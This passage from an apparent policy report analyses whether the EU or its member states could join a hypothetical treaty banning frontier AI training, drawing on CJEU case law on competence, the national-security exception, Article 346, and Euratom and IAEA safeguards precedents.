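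National security is the main exception. The Council, citing the national-security clause, said that the Commission should not discuss the subject or take a position on it at the Conference of the Parties. No member state is a party in its own right, so nobody at the Conference can formally speak for one on national security, although each government may send a representative with the EU delegation.

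The EU is not certain to get 27 votes either. The parties must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus, so any one of them can block this. They might have reason to, because 20 countries besides the EU have signed, and even if all of them ratified, an EU with 27 votes would outvote them combined. The United States or China would probably object to a similar demand in an AI development treaty, unless that treaty's members decided by consensus.

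Recital 8 limits the decision's value as a precedent. Under it, the division of competence for any future agreement, "including in the area of AI", depends on that agreement's specific features. This largely restates the Court's case law, but it also means that governments that accepted EU-only membership in April 2026 did not thereby accept it for a training ban.

The EU ratified the convention in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months. On 23 October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed only the EU's ratification. Even with four more ratifications the next day, the convention could not enter into force before 1 February 2027.

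Smaller disputes about the EU's role have continued. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement by Hungary* (2025), Hungary objected that the EU did not need to formally decide its position on a Council of Europe recommendation about equality and AI. If governments argue over a recommendation, they are likely to argue harder over a treaty that closes down an industry.

### Does the reasoning extend to a training ban?

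The Commission and the Council concluded that the EU had exclusive competence for the convention because it closely matched the AI Act. An AI development treaty would match the Act much less closely, because its central duty would be a ban that the Act does not contain.

Supporters of exclusive competence can answer that the Court compares areas rather than individual rules. The treaty would cover the same companies and much the same models as the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models and, like that chapter, would sort models by computing power. The Commission reads the chapter as already covering pre-training. The planned broadcasting convention might also have contained rights missing from EU law, but the Court still found that the EU had exclusive competence.

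They could add that the treaty would greatly narrow the reach of the AI Act's chapter on systemic risk. If only the joint developer could train above 10²⁴ operations, the strictest duties would apply mainly to that developer, to models that already existed and to smaller ones that the Commission had designated. A treaty that narrows an EU law this much could fairly be said to affect it. The Marrakesh opinion also supports their argument, since the treaty would prohibit something that the AI Act leaves developers free to do.

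But Portugal's argument is stronger for a training ban than it was for the convention. The convention and the AI Act both exclude most development before release, and the Commission cited these matching exclusions as evidence that the two had the same scope. A training ban would apply to activity that both exclude. The Council's description of the Act in its 2026 decision mentions the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems, but not the training of models. In its declaration on private companies, the EU likewise undertook to apply the convention to those that market, make available or use AI systems, but did not mention those that develop them.

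Opponents could also rely on the words "in so far as" in Article 3(2), which suggest that competence may be exclusive for one part of a treaty and not for another. The treaty overlaps substantially with the AI Act in Case A, where a company trains a model to sell. It overlaps little in Case B, where the company keeps the model in-house, and hardly at all in Case D, where a defence ministry does the training. The Act also has no real counterpart to the duty to declare computing clusters.

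Under current law, the case against exclusive EU competence for the whole treaty seems somewhat stronger than the case for it. The Court has usually favoured the Commission in these disputes, but here it would have to find that EU rules largely cover an activity that lawmakers deliberately excluded from them. Even if it did so for commercial training, it would have difficulty reaching the same finding for AI training by the armed forces.

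The EU could change who can join the treaty by legislating first. If it amended the AI Act to ban training, the treaty's ban would overlap with a common rule, and the member states would probably lose the right to agree to it themselves. Lawmakers could also state in the amendment that the EU is to conclude the treaty, which is a separate ground for exclusive competence under Article 3(2). A government that wanted to join the treaty itself would have a reason to oppose the amendment even if it supported the ban.

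### The main purpose and the passenger-data ruling

Before the EU can join, the Council must choose a legal basis for its decision. The choice depends on the decision's predominant purpose, as it does for an EU law. The European Commission noted in its 2025 proposal that a decision can have two legal bases only in exceptional cases, when its purposes are inseparable and neither is incidental. In *Titanium Dioxide* the Court also refused to combine legal bases whose procedures were incompatible.

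Choosing the wrong legal basis can undo an agreement that is already in force. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States required airlines to give its border authorities access to passengers' booking data. European data-protection law restricted such transfers, so in 2004 the Commission declared that the American authorities protected the data adequately, and the Council concluded an agreement under the internal-market power. The European Parliament challenged both decisions (Joined Cases C-317/04 and C-318/04).

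In May 2006 the Court annulled them. The airlines had collected the data to sell tickets, but they were handing it over for public security and law enforcement. The EU's data-protection directive, itself an internal-market law, excluded data processing for those purposes. The Court held that the EU could not use its internal-market power to conclude an agreement about that processing. It left the Commission's decision in effect until the end of September so that flights could continue. In October the EU concluded a new agreement under its separate rules on police cooperation.

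The passenger-data ruling is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI development treaty. As in that case, the existing EU law, the AI Act, is an internal-market law that excludes the activity the treaty would govern, and the treaty's purpose would be security. A developer's lawyers would probably cite the ruling prominently.

There are two good replies. First, the exclusion in the data-protection directive reflected the limits of the Community's powers at the time, while the AI Act's exclusion for development was a policy choice that lawmakers can reverse. Second, the airline agreement served the work of public authorities, whereas a training ban would regulate what companies do. The Court relied on a similar distinction in 2009 when it upheld the legal basis of the telecoms data-storage directive. Neither reply helps much with the model treaty's fourth duty, which binds armed forces.

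### Internal market or foreign policy?

If the Council decided that the treaty was mainly about international security, it could use the common foreign and security policy. Article 37 TEU lets the EU conclude agreements in that field. The two routes differ in almost every respect that a government would care about:

| | Internal market | Common foreign and security policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 114 with Article 218 TFEU | Article 37 TEU with Article 218 TFEU |
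| Usual negotiator | The Commission | The High Representative, the EU's foreign-policy chief |
| Vote in the Council | Qualified majority | Unanimity |
| European Parliament | Must consent | Has a right to information, but no vote |
| Court of Justice | Full review | Limited review, mainly of sanctions and of the border with other EU powers |
| Law inside the EU | The EU can legislate | The EU cannot pass legislation under this policy |

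The voting procedure depends on the treaty's main subject, not on which procedure is more convenient. In cases about partnership agreements with Kazakhstan (2018) and Armenia (2021), the Council had required unanimity because some clauses dealt with security. The Court held that these clauses were incidental and that a qualified majority was enough. A few paragraphs on peace in the preamble of an AI development treaty would therefore not give every government a veto over it.

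In 2016 the Court reached the opposite conclusion in a case about an agreement with Tanzania on transferring suspected pirates. Parliament wanted a legal basis that required its consent, since the agreement dealt with prosecutions. The Court held that foreign policy was the right basis, because the transfers were part of an EU naval operation to protect international peace and security. It still annulled the Council's decision, because the Council had not kept Parliament properly informed.

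The model treaty lies between these cases. Most of its duties would fall on companies, which suggests an internal market measure, but its purpose is security and it would also bind armed forces. The drafters could influence its legal basis. A treaty that set common rules for AI developers and left armies to a separate protocol would fit Article 114 fairly well. One modelled on arms control would look more like foreign policy, even if it banned the same training runs.

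Even if the EU signed the treaty under its foreign-policy powers, it could not use those powers to legislate the ban. It would still need a law under Article 114 or another article, or all 27 member states would have to pass their own laws. The unanimity rule also allows "constructive abstention", under which a government lets a decision pass without having to apply it. A country that used this to stay outside the training ban would attract the developers that the ban was meant to stop.

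### Bringing the member states in as well

If competence is shared, the member states can join alongside the EU, but they do not have a right to. In *Germany v Council* (2017), a case about an international rail convention, the Court confirmed that the EU may exercise a shared external competence by itself if the necessary majority in the Council agrees. A mixed agreement, which both the EU and its members join, is then a political choice, and governments usually make it because they want to keep their own seats. A mixed agreement is legally required if part of the treaty lies outside the EU's powers altogether. A duty binding national armies may well be such a part, depending on how far the national-security clause reaches.

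If the EU has exclusive competence, member states can join the treaty only if the EU empowers them to, as Article 2(1) TFEU allows. The Court of Justice settled who has to propose this in Case C-24/20 (2022). The case concerned the Geneva Act, a treaty that protects regional product names such as Roquefort. The Commission had proposed that the EU join alone. The Council added a clause letting any interested member state join too, partly to secure voting rights for the EU and partly because seven member states already belonged to an older version of the treaty.

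The Court annulled that clause. The Council may amend a Commission proposal but may not change its subject or purpose, and the Commission had deliberately proposed that the EU join alone. The Commission therefore controls whether member states can join a treaty in an exclusive field. This explains why France cared so much about the wording on the AI convention, which says that the Commission itself should propose national membership if the EU does not get its 27 votes.

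All of this assumes that other countries will accept the EU as a party, but the United States and China might draft a treaty open only to states, as the Arms Trade Treaty is. The EU would keep its competence. In Opinion 2/91 (1993), which concerned an International Labour Organization convention that only states can join, the Court said that the member states can exercise the EU's external competence by acting jointly in its interest. The 27 governments would then sign the AI development treaty, but they would first need the EU's authorisation for the parts within its exclusive competence.

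## How much does "national security" take out of the EU's hands?

The model treaty's fourth duty would bind armed forces as well as companies. If the EU has no power over what armies do with AI, only the member states can accept that duty, and an EU law against frontier training would leave defence ministries free to continue it. The dispute is mainly about Article 4(2) TEU, the national-security clause. It requires the EU to respect the state's essential functions, including defending its territory and keeping law and order, and provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

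### Two readings of the clause

On a broad reading, EU law stops applying to a matter as soon as a government classes it as national security, and EU judges cannot review that classification. A defence minister could then exempt a training run from an EU ban by signing a certificate.

On a narrow reading, the clause lets governments choose how to protect their countries, but when a choice affects something that EU law regulates, they must still comply with that law or rely on an exception to it. A court could then ask whether the minister's training run really served national security and whether the country needed the exception.

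The Court of Justice leaned towards the narrow reading in *Johnston* (1986), a case about a police force in Northern Ireland that refused to arm its women officers. The Court held that the treaties contain specific security exceptions but no general one. The Lisbon Treaty added the sentence about sole responsibility in 2009, so governments could argue that it had changed the law.

### The phone-records rulings

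They made that argument in two cases that the Court decided on 6 October 2020. According to the Court's summary, judges in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium had asked about national laws that made telecoms companies store data on their customers' communications or pass it to the authorities. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned British intelligence agencies that collected such data in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18) concerned French rules that required companies to keep everyone's data for a year.

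The British government, with support from France, Poland, Hungary, Sweden and several others, said that intelligence work was an essential function of the state and outside the EU's powers. They also cited the 2006 ruling on airline passenger data.

The Court disagreed, holding that a security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. It found that the EU's directive on privacy in communications applied because the laws imposed duties on private companies. The directive does not apply if an intelligence service intercepts messages with its own equipment and imposes no duties on the companies. The Court distinguished the passenger-data ruling because the older data-protection directive had excluded all data processing for state security, whoever did it.

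So the reach of EU law depended on the text of each directive as well as on Article 4(2). That gives lawmakers some control over a training ban's reach, because they can write a wide security exclusion, as they did in the AI Act, or a narrower one that covers only what the state does itself.

State activity is not always easy to separate from company activity. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the scope of EU law here "unclear and convoluted" and notes that governments increasingly buy spyware and data-mining tools from private firms. A contractor training a model for an army would raise the same difficulty.

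#### National security and public security

The Court defined national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state, such as terrorism. Public security is a wider category that covers crime and disorder, even when they are serious.

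The difference has practical effects, because the Court allows governments to do more against the graver threat:

| Purpose | What telecoms companies may have to store |
|---|---|
| National security | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited and renewable period, while the country faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable |
| Fighting serious crime and preventing serious threats to public security | Traffic and location data only for particular groups or places, or data that the authorities order companies to freeze |
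| Fighting crime in general | Mainly the identity of users |

A court or independent body must be able to check whether the threat to national security exists. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice refused to count even particularly serious crime as a threat to national security, in a case brought by a man convicted of murder in Ireland (C-140/20).

The danger that supporters of an EU training ban describe falls within the Court's definition of national security, because an AI system that escaped human control and disabled power grids would plainly destabilise a country. A developer could therefore argue that preventing this danger is the sole responsibility of each member state, and that the EU has no power to pass the ban.

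This argument probably fails for commercial training. The Czech government made a similar argument against the 2017 firearms directive and lost. The EU has also passed laws on terrorist offences and on the cybersecurity of power companies, while member states remain responsible for national security. But the argument is stronger when a ban restricts the state itself.

### Soldiers' hours and conscription

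The closest rulings on that point concern personnel rather than technology. A Slovenian non-commissioned officer, B.K., spent seven days a month on guard duty, during which he could not leave the barracks. The defence ministry counted eight hours of each day as work and paid him a small stand-by allowance for the rest. He claimed overtime, and Slovenia's supreme court asked whether the EU's working-time directive covered soldiers.

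It does, in part. According to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021), the national-security clause does not put every decision about organising an army outside EU law. It does mean that the working-time rules must not hinder the armed forces' essential tasks, and that EU law must take account of each country's threats and international responsibilities. FRA's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, gives the exact ruling. A soldier's security work falls outside the directive if:

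- it is part of initial or operational training, or of an actual military operation;
- it is so specialised that the army cannot rotate staff to comply with the directive;
- it responds to exceptional events so grave that full compliance would jeopardise measures needed to protect the community;
- a rota would inevitably harm actual military operations.

The directive still covers administration, maintenance, repairs and health care, at least when they are not part of a military operation or the immediate preparation for one. The Court therefore looks at what a soldier is doing, since being a soldier does not by itself take someone outside the directive.

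In an earlier case, by contrast, the CJEU ruled for the member state. Alexander Dory, a young German, objected that Germany conscripted only men, which delayed their careers and, he argued, breached EU rules on equal treatment. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-186/01* (2003) held that EU law "does not govern the Member States' choices of military organisation" for defending their territory or essential interests. Conscription was such a choice, and its effect on careers did not bring it within EU law.

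The Court added in *Dory* that armies have no blanket exemption from EU law. Three years earlier, in *Kreil*, it had ruled against Germany for barring women from almost all armed posts, after Tanja Kreil sought a job maintaining weapons electronics. Germany could decide what sort of army to have, but it had to respect EU equality law when hiring technicians.

Together, the cases suggest that EU law can regulate how an army treats the people who work for it, but not what kind of defence a country has. Engineers on a defence ministry's AI project may well be entitled to rest breaks under EU law, but the decision to build the model at all looks much more like the decision to have conscription, which EU law leaves to member states.

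### Resistance from governments and national courts

France has resisted hardest. After the phone-records rulings, its government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused in April 2021, as its *Connection data* explains. But its judges also held that the French Constitution remains supreme within France, and that they must check whether EU law endangers constitutional requirements that it does not protect equally well. They counted safeguarding the nation's fundamental interests and fighting terrorism among those requirements.

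The Conseil d'État claimed this power but found little need to use it. It ruled that the threat to France was serious enough to justify storing everyone's data, told the government to reassess that threat regularly, and ordered a stronger independent check on access by the intelligence services. It held that storing everyone's data to fight crime was unlawful, except for less sensitive data such as names and internet addresses. However, it let the police use the data that companies kept for national security. The Court of Justice rejected that workaround in its 2022 ruling on the Irish case.

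The dispute over soldiers went much the same way. France and Spain had joined the Slovenian case, according to the French gendarmerie's research centre, CREOGN. A reply to a written question in the Assemblée nationale objected that the Court's distinction between intense activity and ordinary service did not suit a fully professional army, which could not apply the directive on and off.

In December 2021 the Conseil d'État ruled on a challenge by a gendarme who wanted the directive's 48-hour week enforced. French gendarmes have military status, and the Conseil d'État's *European directive on working time* describes a constitutional principle called the free disposal of the armed forces, under which they must be available at all times and in all places. The judges did not apply the principle, because they found that the gendarmerie's existing arrangements already complied with the directive.

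Both rulings avoided a clash because French practice could be read, generously, as compatible with EU law. An EU ban on military training runs would leave no room for such a reading, since the army either may train the model or may not. If France objected to the ban, the free disposal of the armed forces would be an obvious ground for French judges to refuse to apply it. The Commission could take France to the Court of Justice and might win without stopping the training.

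#### Hungary's sovereignty law

Hungary has argued for something close to the broad reading. In 2023 it created a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate people and organisations that might serve foreign interests, with wide powers and no judicial review. The Commission sued in December 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 4 December 2024*, 2025). Hungary answered that its sovereignty, national identity and national security gave it exclusive competence.

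Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court to reject that plea. She reasoned that the office's investigations could affect cross-border business, which EU law protects, according to the CJEU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-829/24* (2026), published on 12 February. She accepted that a state may defend its democracy against foreign interference, but found some of the office's powers disproportionate.

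Her opinion does not bind the judges, and no judgment seems to have followed by early December. Hungary's new parliament voted on 30 June to abolish the office, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). The vote does not automatically end the proceedings, because the Court normally judges an infringement by the situation at the Commission's formal deadline for compliance.

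#### Secret evidence

A government defending a training run would probably say that its reasons were classified. Hungarian immigration cases show how the Court treats that argument. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes a system in which the security services' opinion binds the immigration authority, although neither the authority nor the foreigner may learn the basis for that opinion. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group that has litigated against this system for years.

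In one such case, a man lost his claim to a settlement permit and then received a ten-year entry ban. The CJEU (2026) noted in July that it had already found this kind of procedure contrary to EU law. Since *ZZ* (2013), the court has let states withhold evidence only as far as strictly necessary, and they must at least tell the person the essence of the case against them.

These rulings protect individuals facing expulsion, so they would not apply straightforwardly to a developer complaining that a competitor was favoured. But they show that secrecy does not stop judges from reviewing a security decision.

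### What Article 346 lets a state withhold

Unlike the general national-security clause, Article 346 TFEU contains two specific exceptions, which have hardly changed since 1958. Article 346(1)(a) lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article 346(1)(b) lets a state take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material.

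The exception for information affects the model treaty's second duty, which requires owners to declare large clusters and admit inspectors. A rival could learn a good deal about an army's plans from the number of chips in a military data centre, their location and their hours of use. The exception is not confined to military sites, so a government might also invoke it for a commercial data centre that handles some classified work. The company in Case C might well train its model in such a centre.

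The words "it considers" give governments wide discretion, but the Court still requires proof. In 2009 it ruled against several member states that had imported military equipment without paying customs duty. They had argued, in part, that the paperwork would reveal secrets, but the Court replied that officials who handle customs data have a duty of confidentiality. In 2018 it ruled against Austria, which had hired one company to print passports without a tender, because Austria had not shown that imposing strict secrecy conditions on all bidders would have failed to protect its security.

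A government that turned inspectors away would therefore have to explain why the inspectors' secrecy rules were inadequate. That would be hard if EU officials were checking a chip count, and much easier if Chinese or American nationals working for an international body were inspecting a model that helps to plan submarine patrols.

Whether a member state could lawfully refuse an inspection also depends on who has joined the treaty, because Article 346 is an exception only to duties under EU law. A member state that had joined in its own right would owe the inspection to the other parties under international law, and could not cite the EU treaties as an excuse. If only the EU had joined, the state's duty to cooperate would come from EU law, where Article 346 outranks any agreement the EU concludes. The state could then lawfully refuse the inspection, even though the EU would be in breach of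 the treaty.

#### Is a frontier model a weapon?

The exception for arms applies to products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958. The list includes guided missiles, warships, military electronic equipment, and machines designed exclusively for making or testing listed items. It does not mention AI models. A targeting system might count as military electronic equipment, but a cluster of ordinary AI chips is not designed exclusively for making or testing listed items.

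*InsTiimi* (2012) concerned a product with both civilian and military uses, a turntable for electromagnetic measurements that the Finnish armed forces had bought without following the full EU tendering rules. The Court held that a product with largely similar civilian uses can be exempt from those rules only if the product itself is specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. An army's intention to use it for such purposes is not enough.

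A general-purpose model fails that test, at least at the end of pre-training. A version later adapted for electronic warfare might pass. But the treaty would forbid the large pre-training run, when the military and commercial versions are still the same network.

Measures under the arms exception must also not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. If a government let one company complete a banned training run for the army, and the company then sold a chatbot based on the same model, competitors that had obeyed the ban would have strong grounds to complain.

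#### War and international tension

Article 347 TFEU covers serious internal disturbances, war, and international tension that amounts to a threat of war. It assumes that a state may then take measures that disrupt the single market, and requires member states to consult each other about the disruption. Under Article 348, the Commission or another state can take suspected abuse directly to the Court, which rules in private. The Commission did this in 1994, when Greece closed its border to most trade with what is now North Macedonia. The Court refused to suspend the embargo, and the dispute ended before judgment.

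A government might invoke Article 347 to train a military model during a confrontation with Russia, but it could hardly do so for years of general rivalry. The article also covers obligations a state has accepted "for the purpose of maintaining peace and international security", which could include those under an AI development treaty. The article might therefore help Finland defend a national training ban against free-movement objections, although the Court has said little about this ground.

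### Can a state exempt a run by calling it a security project?

The answer depends largely on who does the training and for whom. The table covers cases where the EU has passed a valid ban on frontier training with no exclusion for security, and a government wants to exempt a particular run.

| Training run | Would the security label exempt it? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's commercial model, which a minister calls strategic | No | Settled in principle |
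| One model for the army and for commercial customers (Case C) | Almost certainly not | No ruling on AI, but several close ones |
| A company's model made only for the army | Perhaps | Open |
| A ministry's own model for military use (Case D) | Probably | No direct ruling, but *Dory* points this way |

Under the phone-records rulings, the government in Case C cannot rely on the "national security" label alone, and *InsTiimi* makes the arms exception very hard to use. The government could still try to prove that the training run was necessary, perhaps by arguing that a hostile state was months away from a decisive military advantage and that only this company had the skills to respond.

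A court would take that seriously if there were evidence for it. The strict conditions for storing phone records, such as a time limit and independent review, came from the right to privacy. A training run does not obviously infringe that right, so judges might set less strict conditions here. But they would surely ask why the company also needed to sell the model to the public.

The company and the government could respond by having the ministry carry out the run on its own cluster, with the company's engineers on loan, and later give the company a copy of the trained model. This would turn Case C into Case D, except that the company could then use the model commercially. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by banning the sale of any model that came from an exempt run. Because that rule would concern products on the market, the internal-market power would support it more easily than it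 supports the training ban itself.

The position of a company that trains solely for the army is less certain. The state can argue that it is equipping its forces, and that it should not matter whether soldiers or contractors operate the chips. The Commission could reply that the firm is a private business in a defence market that EU law already partly governs. The Court's emphasis on private companies in *La Quadrature du Net* favours the Commission, but those companies were carrying out duties that the state had imposed on their ordinary customer business, whereas this contractor's only customer is the state. The wording of the ban would probably decide the case.

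### Can the EU forbid a military run at all?

Case D raises a different problem, because the defence ministry needs no exemption if the EU has no power to bind it.

There is a reasonable argument that the EU has some power over military AI training. The Court has refused for decades to treat armed forces as entirely outside EU law, and some EU legislation applies to them by default. The main EU regulation on chemicals lets member states exempt substances in specific cases where defence requires it, which would be unnecessary if defence were already exempt. The EU's rules on environmental impact assessment likewise let states exclude projects whose sole purpose is defence, case by case. If a military model escaped from its cluster, the damage would also spread across borders, and a member state's sole responsibility for its own security is a poor reason to let it endanger the other 26.

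The opposing argument is stronger. Chemicals law may require an army to use a different solvent, and working-time law may require it to hire more guards, but the country still keeps the defence it chose. A training ban would deny the country a military capability altogether. That is hard to reconcile with *Dory*, or with the Court's statement in the Slovenian case that EU rules must not hinder the armed forces' essential tasks.

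The internal-market power is also a weak legal basis for a ban in Case D, and EU lawmakers have tended to leave defence out of their rules. The AI Act has a military exclusion, and the 2023 energy-efficiency directive requires large data centres to publish information about their energy use but exempts those that serve only defence and civil protection. The Court has also held that the Euratom Treaty, which covers nuclear energy, does not apply to military matters.

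EU law might still cover some of a defence ministry's training runs. A model built to process payroll and hospital records would resemble the administrative and health services that the Court kept inside the working-time directive. This distinction is fragile for frontier models, because a model capable enough to be worth banning can usually both process payroll and help plan an air strike. The ministry could take the training run outside EU law just by showing that it wanted the model for that military purpose.

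The EU could instead try to use its foreign and security policy, through a unanimous Council decision committing all 27 governments to keep their armed forces' AI training below the treaty's threshold. The decision would be legally binding, but judicial review is so limited in this field that a government that breached it would face little more than pressure from other member states.

Article 4(2) does not prevent member states from choosing to give up military AI training runs. It leaves national security to them, and a government may decide that its country is safer if no army, including its own, trains such models. The government can commit to this by joining the treaty in its own right, where the rules on membership allow it.

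## How has Europe divided earlier treaties on nuclear material and arms?

European governments have given up some military options by treaty and let European inspectors into private plants that handle material usable in bombs. They divided the legal work differently each time. The nuclear arrangements most resemble a treaty on AI development, because they combine a ban, a register of sensitive sites, inspections and a form of common ownership.

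### A separate treaty for nuclear energy

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. All 27 EU states now belong to Euratom. It uses the EU's institutions but remains legally separate, and the European Parliament can do little more than give its opinion on Euratom matters.

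The founders mainly wanted energy, which Europe was short of. The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, would export only to buyers who kept the material in civilian use and could trace it. Controls also offered a way to stop West Germany from building nuclear weapons. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, recounts this history in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). In her view, the controls serve economic purposes more than the prevention of weapons, although nuclear trade depends on both. Governments accepted inspectors partly because inspections gave them access to fuel. A treaty that only banned frontier training would not give them a similar benefit, though one that shared the joint developer's models might.

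#### Ownership without possession

Article 86 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials" the property of the Community. These are plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and the Council can add other fissile materials by qualified majority. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly acquired these materials an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to inspection and a few other duties, so a power company can use fuel that the Community owns.

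The treaty also created a supply agency with an option on material produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. In practice, companies usually negotiate their own contracts and the agency signs them.

#### What the inspectors check

The Commission must satisfy itself that users do not divert nuclear material from the use they declared. Plant operators declare the technical characteristics of their installations, keep records of their material and report directly to the Commission, without needing their government's permission. Anyone who wants to reprocess used fuel needs the Commission's approval for the chemical technique.

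Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. A government may send its own officials along, but they may not delay the visit. If someone refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President decides within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

If a company breaches the rules, the Commission may issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin lists eight such decisions between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and the other put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration. There may have been so few because companies behaved well or because the Commission was cautious.

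The Euratom Treaty does not forbid nuclear weapons. Under it, the Commission checks whether users of nuclear material do what they declared with it. France, a founding member, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

#### Where civil control stops

Under Article 84, the Commission may not treat material differently because of its intended use, so a military purpose does not by itself exempt it from checks. These checks, called safeguards, end only when the material is being specially processed for defence needs or, after that processing, has been placed in a military establishment under an operational plan.

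A similar rule for AI would work well in Case C, where one model serves the army and commercial customers. Inspectors could monitor the large pre-training run, because the company would still be building a general-purpose model, and would withdraw only when the company began adapting a copy for the army. The rule would be less useful in Case D, since the defence ministry could describe its whole training run as special processing for defence.

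### One agreement for 26 countries

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Euratom is not a party to the treaty, so each European government joined in its own name.

The checks were harder to divide because Euratom was already inspecting the same plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries conclude safeguards agreements individually or together, and on 5 April 1973 seven of Euratom's members signed a single agreement (INFCIRC/193) jointly with Euratom and the IAEA. It took effect in February 1977, and 26 EU countries, all except France, are now parties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025).

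The IAEA's *Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973) divides duties among the states, Euratom and the IAEA. The states accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Euratom applies its own safeguards and undertakes to cooperate with the IAEA in doing so. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly through independent measurements.

A protocol to the agreement keeps the two inspectorates from duplicating each other's work. Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a list of changes every month. IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and, where that is enough, only observe Euratom's inspectors. IAEA inspectors can carry out other checks if both sides have agreed on them in advance, or if an unforeseen problem makes them essential and urgent.

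This arrangement could suit the model treaty's second duty, which covers declaring and inspecting computing clusters. European inspectors would carry out most inspections, and an international body would check their results. China or the United States might object that Europe was inspecting itself, so the IAEA's right to take its own measurements is an important part of the arrangement.

Article 14 of the agreement covers military uses that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as fueling a submarine's reactor. A government may take material out of safeguards for such a use if it informs the IAEA and makes clear that the material will not go into a weapon. It must agree the timing and reporting with the IAEA but need not reveal anything classified about the military project. Safeguards resume when the material returns to civilian use. An AI treaty could borrow this procedure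 for military work below its threshold. The procedure could not cover a secret training run above the threshold, because the treaty would forbid it.

#### France's separate position

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries, including France, as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France does not have to accept IAEA safeguards, but it voluntarily accepted some in a three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA.

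Under the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981), France chooses which material and installations the agreement covers. It can remove an installation from the list at any time, and can withdraw material if it first informs Euratom and the IAEA. The stated aim was to encourage other countries to accept safeguards, which under the agreement's own terms differs from the purpose of agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons.

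Euratom inspectors have broader access in France, because the Euratom Treaty covers civil material in every member state. But some French sites may also help produce material for defence, and a European Commission regulation sets special procedures for them.

France is under much weaker international nuclear checks than the other 26 EU countries. An AI treaty could create the same gap if it let countries keep existing military frontier programmes. A French exception would matter more for AI than for plutonium, since copying a model is far easier than moving fissile material.

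### When member states could not join without Euratom

In the late 1970s, governments were negotiating a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The member states intended to join without Euratom. Belgium doubted that they could and asked the Court of Justice to rule on the question.

Article 103 of the Euratom Treaty sets out an unusual procedure. A member state must send the Commission any draft agreement with another country on a matter within that treaty. The Commission has a month to object. If it objects, the state may not conclude the agreement until it has satisfied the Commission or obtained a favourable ruling from the Court.

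The European Court of Justice held in Ruling 1/78, published as *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), that member states could join the convention only if Euratom also joined for the matters within its own powers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 2007* (2007) later restated this. The Court read "safeguards" broadly, to cover protecting material from thieves as well as catching a user who changes its purpose. It added that Euratom owned the fissile material, so any loss directly concerned Euratom.

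But Euratom could not join the convention alone either, because prosecution and extradition remained with the member states. The convention therefore became a mixed agreement. In January 1979, Tony Benn, then Britain's energy secretary, told Parliament that the Community "must be associated with member States" in accepting the convention, but that the Community's exact role was still undecided (Hansard, 1979). Euratom and all the member states eventually became parties.

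The European Court of Justice also read Euratom's powers broadly in 2002. When Euratom joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Council declared that Euratom had powers over radiation protection and emergency information but not over the siting or safe operation of reactors. The Court annulled part of that declaration in its *Judgment of the Court* (2002). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Court refused to draw "an artificial distinction" between protecting people's health and making sources of radiation safe.

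The EU could cite both rulings to claim a right to join an AI treaty, but they support that claim only partly. In those cases, the Court could rely on a treaty that expressly gave Euratom inspectors, ownership rights and a common market in nuclear goods. The EU has no comparable powers over AI training and would have to rely on the AI Act instead.

### A training reactor and a damaged submarine

Euratom's powers do not cover military activity, even when that activity could harm civilians. The Commission tested this limit in two cases against the United Kingdom and lost both.

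The Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, had a small reactor called Jason from 1962 to 1996. The defence ministry used it for research and to train staff for the navy's nuclear submarines. When the ministry dismantled the reactor, the Commission asked for its plans for the radioactive waste. Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty requires member states to provide such plans so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state.

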